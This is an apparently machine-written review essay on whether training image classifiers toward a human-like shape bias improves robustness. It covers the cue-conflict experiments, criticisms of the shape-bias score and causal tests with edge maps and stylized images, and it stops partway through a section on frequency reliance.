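# Whether human-like visual biases are the right target for robust machine vision

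## The argument for copying human vision

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the category of the object in it. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs instead of following hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's answers match the labels. The standard training set in this research is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks reached high accuracy on new photographs of the same sort years ago, but their accuracy fell much faster than people's on noisy, faded or hand-drawn pictures. Researchers call a classifier robust if it keeps its accuracy when images differ from the training images.

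One proposal for closing that gap was to make networks recognise objects the way people do. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely on texture, the repeating surface pattern of fur, bark or brick. If relying on shape explains why people recognise objects so well in bad images, a network that relies on shape should do well on them too. The idea combines a finding from child psychology with an experiment on networks.

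### Shape in word learning

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds, and adults, a small U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) describes the task in detail. With the dax still in view, the experimenters offered two more objects and asked which of them was also a dax. Some alternatives had the same shape but were a different size, covered in cloth or made of sponge. Others had the same size and material but a different shape. The participants had never seen the object or heard the word before, so they could not answer from memory. Children and adults tended to extend the word to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture differed.

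Psychologists named this preference the shape bias, and it has held up, with qualifications. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, reviewed thirty years of follow-up work. A child's vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does, and toddlers whom experimenters taught to attend to shape early went on to learn nouns faster outside the laboratory. But the preference bends with the material. If the stuff is not solid and the experimenter says "some dax" instead of "a dax", English-speaking children attend to what it consists of. If the object has features that suggest an animal, three-year-olds want the texture to match as well. Kucker and colleagues conclude that shape is the first best guess about a new category, which people later supplement with much else. Nor does the bias come free with eyes and a vocabulary: the border collie that van der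 Zee and colleagues tested extended "dax" by size after ten minutes' acquaintance with the object, and tended towards texture after 39 days. (It was one dog.)

The child's task requires little visual skill. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the toy shapes are simple and the match is exact, so the child mostly needs to know that shape, not colour or size, decides what a thing is called. Recognising a familiar object at a glance is a different task, and a separate experiment measured how much people rely on shape when they do it.

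### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran that experiment on people and networks with the same pictures. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, then the dominant design. Later authors usually date the paper to 2019, when it appeared at a conference.)

The team began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant, bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock, keyboard). They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, this was a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no comparable surface texture, so the team used a photograph filled with bottles. They kept only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly, since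 a texture that no network recognises could not be used to test whether networks rely on texture or shape.

Next they combined the two sets by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another and keeps the layout. Combining a tabby cat with a patch of elephant skin, for example, produces a cat shape with elephant skin all over it and the background. This kind of picture is called a cue-conflict image. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings, or 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, and so did not conflict, which left 1,200.

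Ten people then looked at the images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds according to the appendix, or 300 according to the main text. A burst of visual noise followed, to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with the networks fairer. Viewers had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the team mapped the fine categories onto the 16 coarse ones, counting "tabby cat" as cat, for example.

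The score is a simple fraction. Let N_shape be the number of images that a viewer or network assigns to the category of the shape, and N_texture the number it assigns to the category of the texture. Then

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

A score of 1 means that every counted answer followed shape, and 0 means that every one followed texture. Answers that match neither category are excluded, which later drew criticism. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, reports both percentages for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network gave the shape's category on 11.7% of the images and the texture's on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 0.195.

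In the original experiment, people scored 0.96. The four networks scored 0.43 (AlexNet), 0.31 (GoogLeNet), 0.22 (ResNet-50) and 0.17 (VGG-16). People labelled the elephant-skinned cat a cat, while the networks mostly labelled it an elephant. Even when Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, those people still showed a substantial shape bias.

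### Retraining a network on stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that training on ImageNet leads networks to rely on texture, even though its photographs show whole objects. Texture alone is often enough to classify these images. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to take in an outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. So they built Stylized-ImageNet, a version in which texture was useless, by repainting every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a stock of 79,434. This removes the texture of a lemur's fur but mostly preserves the animal's outline. On these images, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10%.

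A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images reached a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.22 for the same architecture after ordinary training. The texture preference therefore came from the data, not the architecture.

The team then compared four versions of the network to see what else had changed. They tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on an object-detection task (Pascal VOC, where the network must also locate the object), and on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

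| Training images | ImageNet accuracy, first guess (%) | Detection score (higher is better) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both stylized images and ordinary photographs cut the error on the damaged images of ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs produced a network slightly more accurate than the standard one. The network trained only on stylized images, which had scored 0.81, did about as well as the standard network on ImageNet-C. It did better on all three kinds of noise and considerably worse on two of the four kinds of blur.

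The same network did much better on a second set of distortions, which included added noise, reduced contrast and filtered detail. The team had human results on these from earlier work. The stylized-only network beat the standard one on almost all of them, with blurring the exception, and came close to human accuracy without having trained on any of them. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one specific distortion generally gained nothing against others, so a gain across many at once was new.

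### Three kinds of robustness

All of those tests concern damage that a computer applies to a photograph. "Robustness" has at least two other meanings in this literature, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Robustness to corruption is accuracy on images that noise, blur, weather effects or compression have degraded. ImageNet-C is the usual example.

Robustness to natural shift is accuracy on images that come from a different source from the training images and that no one has altered to make them harder. ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories, is a severe case of natural shift. Hermann and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 22.4% of the sketches.

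Robustness to attack is accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them while people still see the original object. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for people to notice, yet the network could label it as another animal. Unlike the effects of fog, these changes are chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

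Hermann and colleagues cite evidence that networks robust to simple corruptions may not be robust to natural distribution shift, and that a network hardened against one family of attacks can remain vulnerable to others. A claim that a network is "more robust" is therefore incomplete without the test used to measure it.

### The argument in steps

The case for human vision as a target starts with cue weighting, which is how much each kind of evidence (shape, texture, colour) counts in a decision when the kinds conflict.

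1. People are robust: they go on recognising objects in images that defeat machines.
2. People weight shape heavily.
3. People's robustness comes from that weighting.
4. A machine with the same weighting would gain the same robustness.

It follows that engineers who want robust classifiers should train them to weight cues as people do.

The first premise was hard to dispute in 2018 but is less secure now. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that models outperform people on some corruptions. The figure of 0.96 supports the second premise, at least for brief looks at pictures of this kind.

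The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least direct support. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable, so an observer who relies on shape loses less. They called this a "compellingly simple explanation" of human robustness, but they did not test it by changing people's cue weighting and then measuring how well those people coped with noise. They retrained a network, so their experimental evidence bears on the fourth premise. It supports the third only by analogy, because what helped the network presumably also helps people.

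Researchers still make this argument. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that roughly imitate the development of human eyesight. The images start out blurred, with weak contrast and muted colour, and become clearer on a schedule based on measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. One ResNet-50 trained this way reached a shape bias of 0.90, against 0.34 for the same network trained only on sharp images. Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to corruption and adversarial attack, which extends the claim beyond the kind of robustness measured in the 2018 experiments.

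### Predictor, cause and goal

Discussions of shape bias often run three claims together, and evidence for one tends to get spent on the others.

The weakest claim is that shape bias predicts robustness. Ranking networks by shape bias should help predict which will do well on damaged or unfamiliar images. This requires only a correlation, so the claim could be true, and useful for choosing between networks, even if shape bias contributed nothing to robustness.

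The causal claim, in the words of the 2018 paper's subtitle, is that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". To establish this, an experimenter has to change a network's shape bias while holding other things constant, as later work with edge maps tried to do. This is difficult because changing the shape bias means changing the training, which also affects the network's other properties. Hermann and colleagues, for example, added random noise to half of the training images and saw the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rise from 0.195 to 0.307. But a network trained on noisy images would probably handle noise better whatever its shape bias, so shape bias and robustness could rise together without either causing the other.

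The third claim is that shape bias should be a training goal. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) adopts this goal to make networks more robust to image corruption. Showing that shape bias causes robustness would not be enough to justify the goal, because training for it can have drawbacks and other methods may work better. The most shape-biased network that Hermann and colleagues trained with their combined image alterations had a shape bias of 0.62. Its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on sketches but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary photographs. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which images the network will process and whether another method could achieve the same robustness with fewer drawbacks. Geirhos and colleagues were more cautious than their subtitle implies, recommending shape-based networks as a starting point for tasks where knowledge of the field suggests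 that shape will help.

Shape-biased networks are also desirable for a reason unrelated to robustness. Vision scientists use networks as models of human sight, and a network that classifies the cat as an elephant is a poor model. The benchmark that Wolff and colleagues work with therefore counts a higher shape bias as closer agreement with people, which for that purpose is a success in itself. For someone building a classifier that has to work in fog, shape bias is a proxy for accuracy in fog, which they would still have to check.

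## What the shape-bias score measures

The shape-bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so it does not measure how often a network recognises either one.

Suppose two networks classify the 1,200 cue-conflict images. The first gives 700 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 200 answers that match neither, so it scores 700 / 1,000, or 0.70. The second gives 18 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 1,180 that match neither, so it scores 18 / 20, or 0.90. The second network has the higher shape-bias score, although it recognised the shape in only 1.5% of the images, compared with 58% for the first.

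No published network is as bad as the second one, but the score still excludes many answers. Hermann and colleagues published both percentages for a ResNet-50, which matched neither the shape nor the texture category on 40% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The score can also rise while a network gets worse. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) stored the internal numbers of trained ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but the shape-bias score rose.

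The score also depends on which answers are permitted, and the benchmark permits only 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a cat-shaped image, removing "rabbit" from the list turns a mistake into a shape answer. Kim and colleagues tested many convolutional networks and found that, on average, the networks named the right shape on 4% of the images and the right texture on 21% when all labels counted. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

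### Shape inside the textures

The test images are harder to fix than the arithmetic. Style transfer should carry over only texture, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that it also carries over colour and pieces of outline. Geirhos and colleagues originally defined a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, which may contain small shapes. A network that answers "bottle" may therefore have recognised the shape of the little bottles in a bottle texture, but the benchmark still records a texture answer.

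Kim and colleagues tested how well the stylized images separate shape from texture by comparing networks' accuracy on them with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy in identifying the stylized shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, so the images seem to preserve local contours better than whole outlines. Accuracy in identifying the textures also correlated with accuracy on the shape-only images, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

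People also have trouble identifying the textures. When 88 participants named the shapes and textures in sampled images, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from viewers who could not identify the texture.

### Weakening one cue at a time

When cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it isn't the cue the network needs for ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and measured how much accuracy remained.

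They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disturb the overall layout. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up the parts of the object. A filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges weakened the texture, and conversion to grey removed the colour. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names. The table shows the fraction of its original accuracy that each observer kept. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

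| Observer | Layout shuffled (3 × 3) | Parts shuffled (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

A classifier that depended mainly on texture should suffer most from the smoothing. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. It coped with tiles about 75 pixels wide and failed with tiles about 37 pixels wide, which suggests that it needed structures larger than the grain of fur or brick. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning contours and parts, and that better training reduces the dependence. (Networks trained on medical or satellite images gave different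 profiles.)

The columns are not quite comparable, though. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in this experiment left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger damage to one cue will produce a larger drop in any observer that uses both. The shuffled tiles also add false edges, as they acknowledge. So the claim in their title is stronger than this experiment supports, although it does show that a ResNet-50 uses much more than texture.

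The human results don't clearly support the original account either. People kept three quarters of their accuracy when the object was cut into 36 pieces and scrambled, and lost almost none from any other change. They depended less than the basic ResNet-50 on every cue, including local shape. These results are at least as consistent with people using whatever evidence is left as with people depending on shape.

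### The background and the answer screen

The elephant skin also covers the background, so a network that pools evidence from the whole picture detects texture everywhere but shape only where the cat is.

Children in the word-learning experiments never faced this problem, because the texture of a wooden toy stops at its edge. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested networks on a task closer to the children's. On each trial a network received an anchor picture, a second picture with the same shape but a different texture, and a third with the same texture but a different shape. The researchers compared the lists of numbers that the network computes for each picture just before its final answer, to see which of the two alternatives was closer to the anchor. This procedure discards no trials and needs no category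 names.

With the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape on only 2% of trials. The researchers then faded the textured background to white in steps, and every model they tested made more shape matches as it faded. On a plain white background, the ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape. Two vision transformers, a newer kind of network that relates patches across an entire image, made shape matches on 70% to 80% of trials.

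The matching task has its own weakness, because even an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, strongly preferred shape. It may have been responding only to the overlap between two objects in the same position. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, every model still chose shape more often than chance. To come closer to the children's task, they then made 256 unfamiliar figures from 16 shapes and 16 textures. With these figures in random positions, the untrained network dropped to chance, and the trained ResNet-50 chose shape more often than it did. But models in general chose shape less often than they had with familiar objects, and some preferred texture when the figures were large.

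The background effect also appears outside the matching task. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) masked the background texture and recomputed an accuracy-corrected version of the shape-bias score for 86 models, and scores rose consistently. For ordinary networks, the gain from masking the test images was about as large as the gain from training on stylized images. Wolff and colleagues raised the score by blurring the images, also without retraining.

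People scored 0.96 even when the texture covered the whole image, so the background does not explain the difference between people and networks. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks might have trouble separating an object from its background, which is a real shortcoming but a different one from preferring texture.

They also question the human score, as do Burgert and colleagues. Participants clicked on icons that showed outlines, so someone who noticed both a cat and elephant skin, and did not know which to report, might well have chosen the icon that looked like the picture. The control experiment in which people tried to report the texture cannot rule this out if they used the same screen.

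### Shading and solid form

An experiment designed for another purpose provides better evidence on the icons. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when pictures keep the shading and shadows that reveal an object's solid form. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles and covered each view with 100 different textures, on a black background. This gave them 120,000 shaded images, and they made another 120,000 showing the same objects as flat, textured silhouettes.

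Students named the shapes in one block of trials and the textures in the next by pressing a key assigned to each category. Without shading, they got 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures right. People therefore identify shapes better than textures even when they don't answer by clicking icons, at least when they know which cue to report.

The five networks in the study gave the shape's label for 35% of the flat images and the texture's label for 27%. With shading added, those figures were 46% and 19%, and the average shape bias rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The networks had therefore seemed insensitive to shape partly because the flat images lacked much of the shape information.

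Cutler and colleagues doubt that the networks used shading as people do. Shading made no significant difference to people's accuracy when they saw objects from typical angles, but it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% at unusual angles, such as from behind. Networks improved more at typical angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. If they are right, a network may give the correct shape answer without using the ability that people use.

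In a further experiment, Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into a category. The network's accuracy on the shapes of the shaded objects rose from 62% to 97.7%. This figure is inflated because they had also used most of those images for the retraining. Still, the earlier layers evidently already captured the shape information, and the original network had given it too little weight.

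### Visual anagrams

Depending on the test, shape can include an object's outline, its parts or its shading. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly, to mean how the parts are arranged into a whole. Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures that differ only in this arrangement. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, which form, for instance, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

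To produce the pairs, an image generator started from random noise and cleaned it up in steps. For a wolf and elephant pair, it computed two corrections at every step, one to make the first arrangement more like a wolf and one to make the second more like an elephant, and applied both to the shared pieces. The set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts. A network cannot raise its score by ignoring texture, because both pictures have the same texture.

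An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 17% of the pairs. Networks restricted to small patches managed between 1% and 6%, so the seams between neighbouring pieces do not give the answer away. A vision transformer trained only on category labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of similar size and ImageNet accuracy that had learned from captions, scored 78%. The best models came close to people. (The human participants again answered by clicking icons.)

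Doshi and colleagues then looked at three methods known to raise shape bias: training on stylized images, adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), and switching off all but the most active units in each layer. All three raised the shape-bias score substantially but barely changed the anagram score. Across the 86 models, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

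### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues still compared shape with texture but changed both the pictures and the formula. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. From 300 photographs of each, they made pictures that contained only one of the two cues. Agreement between human viewers rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

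The new formula uses the rank of the correct label among all the labels that the network can give. If r_i is that rank for image i, and there are N images, then

shape sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i

Shape sensitivity is 1 if the network ranks the image's shape class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Texture sensitivity uses the same scoring for the texture class. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A network that recognises almost nothing has low sensitivity to both shape and texture, whatever its shape preference.

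Some models ranked differently on the new test. In a comparison of 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, adversarial training raised shape preference on the old score more than training specifically to use shape did. On the new test, adversarial training did not significantly change the preference, and it did not improve sensitivity to either cue. All three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, significantly preferred shape on the new test, but only one did on the old. As one would expect, the low-precision ResNets lost sensitivity to both cues as their accuracy fell.

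Swin is a transformer that analyses small windows of an image and gradually merges them. It had a lower shape preference than some related models on the old images but a higher shape sensitivity than the standard vision transformer on the new ones. Cutler and colleagues, whose images do set the cues against each other, found it the most texture-biased of their five networks. These findings could both be true, because Swin may recognise shapes well when shape is the only cue and still follow texture when the two conflict.

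That also limits the new test, which measures how well a network can use each cue alone. This is not quite what the original experiment measured. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that each training method had the effect they expected, so those results are weak evidence that the expectations were right. For example, stylized training raised shape preference on their test but hardly changed the anagram score. Their definition of shape includes local detail, while the anagrams test only the arrangement.

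### What the score can still do

The same standard network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, now has at least six shape scores.

| Test | Share of shape over texture |
|---|---|
| Original images, naming the category (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.22 |
| Original images, matching to an anchor (Tartaglini and colleagues) | 0.02 |
| The same matching task, white background (Tartaglini and colleagues) | slightly above 0.5 |
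| Shape and texture in separate pictures (Kim and colleagues) | 0.51 |
| Textured silhouettes on black (Cutler and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| The same objects with shading (Cutler and colleagues) | 0.69 |

These figures are not on a single scale, because the calculations differ and details of the training may differ too. Even so, they make it hard to describe the network's shape bias as a fixed trait.

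The old score is still useful for comparing models on the same images. It clearly separates an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.22) from one trained on stylized images (0.81), and its correlation with the anagram score is far from zero. Doshi and colleagues criticize the score but still call it a "valuable comparative diagnostic". Publishing the two accuracies beside the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues did, would prevent the worst misreadings.

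The gap between people and networks also persists under every change of method, though the best recent models partly close it. People identified 87% of the shapes in Cutler's flat images, while the networks' shape and texture answers together came to about 61%. Even if every texture answer counted as a shape answer, no network in that study would have matched people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they were told to name the shape and the networks were not, but instructions alone could not have made the networks recognise the objects they missed.

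### Copying a poorly measured trait

The second premise of the argument from human vision still holds if it claims only that people are much better than most networks at recognising objects by shape. The problem is the fourth premise, that a machine with human cue weighting will be as robust as people. A developer can train a network towards the human score of 0.96 by making it ignore texture, with little improvement in how it puts the parts of an object together. If the human advantage comes from putting parts together, the network will match people's score without gaining the ability that makes them robust.

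This can be used to defend the proposal as well as to criticize it. If networks with a high shape bias turn out to be no more robust than others, a defender can reply that those networks never learned to see shape as people do. Doshi and colleagues provide some support for that reply. Across the 86 models, they found that the anagram score correlated with robustness to noise at 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the old score. But the models also differ in size, training data and design, any of which could produce the correlation. To test whether better shape recognition causes robustness, an experimenter would have to improve a network's recognition of shape, confirm the improvement with a better measure than the old score, and then check whether robustness increased.

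## Whether shape bias causes robustness

Training on stylized images made networks both more shape-biased and more resistant to image corruption. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* cites this result to explain why researchers then looked for other ways to increase shape bias. But shape bias and robustness can increase together for at least three reasons.

- **Shape bias causes robustness.** This is the original explanation, that outlines survive damage which spoils texture.
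- **Robustness causes shape bias.** A network that has learned to withstand noise cannot depend on fine surface detail, so it falls back on shape.
- **Something else causes both.** Repainting photographs in thousands of styles varies their colour, contrast and fine detail. That variety could teach a network to tolerate many kinds of damage and, separately, make texture useless as a clue.

These explanations predict different results. If shape bias causes robustness, any training that raises shape bias should also raise robustness. If robustness causes shape bias, raising shape bias should not improve robustness, but any method that makes a network more robust should also make it more shape-biased. If the variety of the training images causes both, changing those images should make it possible to produce either trait without the other.

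Any change to training affects more than shape bias, so the practical test is to raise shape bias by several different methods and check whether robustness improves each time.

### Training on edge maps

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues ran that experiment in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021). They picked 20 ImageNet categories at random, which gave them 25,784 training photographs. They mostly used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50.

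An edge detector turned each photograph into an edge map, a line drawing that keeps the outlines and discards texture and colour. The network trained first on the edge maps and then on edge maps and ordinary photographs together. In the second stage, the team also scrambled some statistics of the network's internal signals that carry a photograph's style. Other networks went through the same two stages with different pictures in place of the edge maps. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in general ability cannot explain the results.

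The team measured accuracy on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and counted shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images.

| Training images besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
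| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with the photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

A network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network, but its average accuracy on corrupted images was almost three points lower. It did better than the ordinary network on speckle noise (68% against 61%) but worse on frost (61% against 67%). The most robust network was trained on an equal blend of stylized edges and the original photograph. It gave only 22 shape answers, fewer than any other specially trained network.

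Mummadi and colleagues compare counts of shape answers here rather than the standard ratio. By the ratio, the network trained on stylized photographs scores 34 / 36, or 0.94, and the edge-map network scores 46 / 61, or 0.75. Their claim that edge maps produce the stronger shape bias therefore depends on the measure, although a test with shuffled tiles supports it. On either measure, the edge-map network has a much stronger shape bias than the ordinary network, whose ratio is 0.22, but its average robustness is no better. The blended network's ratio is 0.63, which is well below the stylized networks' but nearly three times the ordinary network's.

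A further control suggests that stylization is the common cause of shape bias and robustness. The team trained a different architecture, DenseNet-121, on photographs blended with either plain or stylized edge maps. With plain edge maps, the network reached 65.0% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 62.7% after ordinary training, and gave 69 shape answers on a set of 400 images. With stylized edge maps, it reached 79.0% and gave 118 shape answers.

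Networks that gained shape bias from plain edge maps did not become more robust, as they should have if stylization makes networks robust by making them shape-biased. Robustness fell more on a ResNet-50, where accuracy on corrupted images dropped from 58.0% to 52.2% as shape answers rose from 65 to 164 out of 400.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization acts as data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, and that the higher shape bias is a byproduct. Styles taken from other photographs in the training set worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

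They also froze the filters of an ordinary network and used blurred images to adjust only the scaling and offset applied to its signals between layers. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%, but this doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar damage because the network was adjusted on the same blur it was tested on. Making the same adjustment with stylized images raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. These results suggest that ordinary training had already produced features that survive blur and features that capture shape, but had given them little weight. It is unknown whether these are the same features.

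### What edge maps leave out

An edge map lacks much more than texture. It has no colour or shading, and training on such odd pictures might do harm that hides a small benefit from shape bias. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, add that edge maps convey little about shape when something partly hides the object. (They also object that Mummadi and colleagues tested few natural kinds of damage, but the averages cover all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including weather effects.)

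A newer experiment avoids part of this problem. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a teacher network on edge maps of ImageNet images. They then trained a student network, a ResNet-34, with only colour photographs as input, teaching it both to predict the photographs' labels and to match the teacher's outputs for the corresponding edge maps.

They made another student in the same way from a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so picks up edges well. For comparison, they trained networks on stylized images, noisy images and adversarial examples. The last column of the table covers very fine-grained noise, which lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 29.6 points. A positive figure means that a network lost that many fewer points than the ordinary one.

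| Training | Photographs (%) | Change on sketches (points) | Improvement on fine noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | – | – |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1 | +4.2 | −5.9 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | +4.4 | +17.4 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 72.2 | +7.1 | +19.3 |
| Noisy images | 74.4 | +1.7 | +13.4 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | −2.4 | +28.1 |

The edge-map student got better at sketches and worse at noise, and adversarial training had the opposite effects. The sketches matter for the objection that networks with a high shape-bias score have not really learned to recognise shapes. This student did learn something about shape that carried over to hand drawings, and fine noise still hurt it more than it hurt the ordinary network. (Its shape-bias score barely moved, from 0.21 to 0.27.)

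The event-camera student is better evidence that shape bias helps. It improved on both tests, its shape-bias score rose to 0.38, and Kihara and colleagues attribute its robustness to a reliance on edges. But the same reliance is a disadvantage under severe pixelation, which breaks up outlines. There the student kept less of its accuracy than the ordinary network, though it kept more under JPEG compression, which removes fine texture. If reliance on shape causes robustness, it does so only for damage that leaves the shape intact.

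### One architecture, 48 ways of training it

Experiments like these compare a handful of networks. Gavrikov and Keuper's *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared 48, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data. Some were trained on altered or stylized images, some on adversarial examples of increasing strength, and others with newer general-purpose recipes.

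Comparing models with the same architecture removes an important source of spurious correlation. Vision transformers tend to have a higher shape bias and better robustness than older convolutional networks, so the two traits will correlate across a mix of these models even if different design features cause them. Gavrikov and Keuper report that many published correlations disappeared once they held the architecture constant.

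They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, corrupted and unusually hard photographs, pictures in other media (sketches, cartoons, stylized images), and adversarial attacks. The clearest pattern was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The network that scored best on the unusually hard photographs had a shape bias of only 0.17.

Among adversarially trained networks, performance on every group of tests rose with shape bias and then fell. On attacks and on pictures in other media, the best of these networks had a shape bias of about 0.5, far below the human 0.96. But these networks differed almost only in the strength of the attacks they had trained on, and performance also rose and then fell with attack strength. Attack strength may therefore be another common cause of shape bias and performance.

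For all the other networks, shape bias correlated only with performance on pictures in other media, and only moderately. Even that correlation is partly an artifact of training, because the test pictures include Stylized-ImageNet, on which some of the shape-biased networks had trained.

Gavrikov and Keuper ran the same comparison for how much networks rely on coarse or fine detail. They filtered images to keep only the coarse structure, which people recognise easily, or only the fine detail, which looks mostly like noise to people. They divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the originals.

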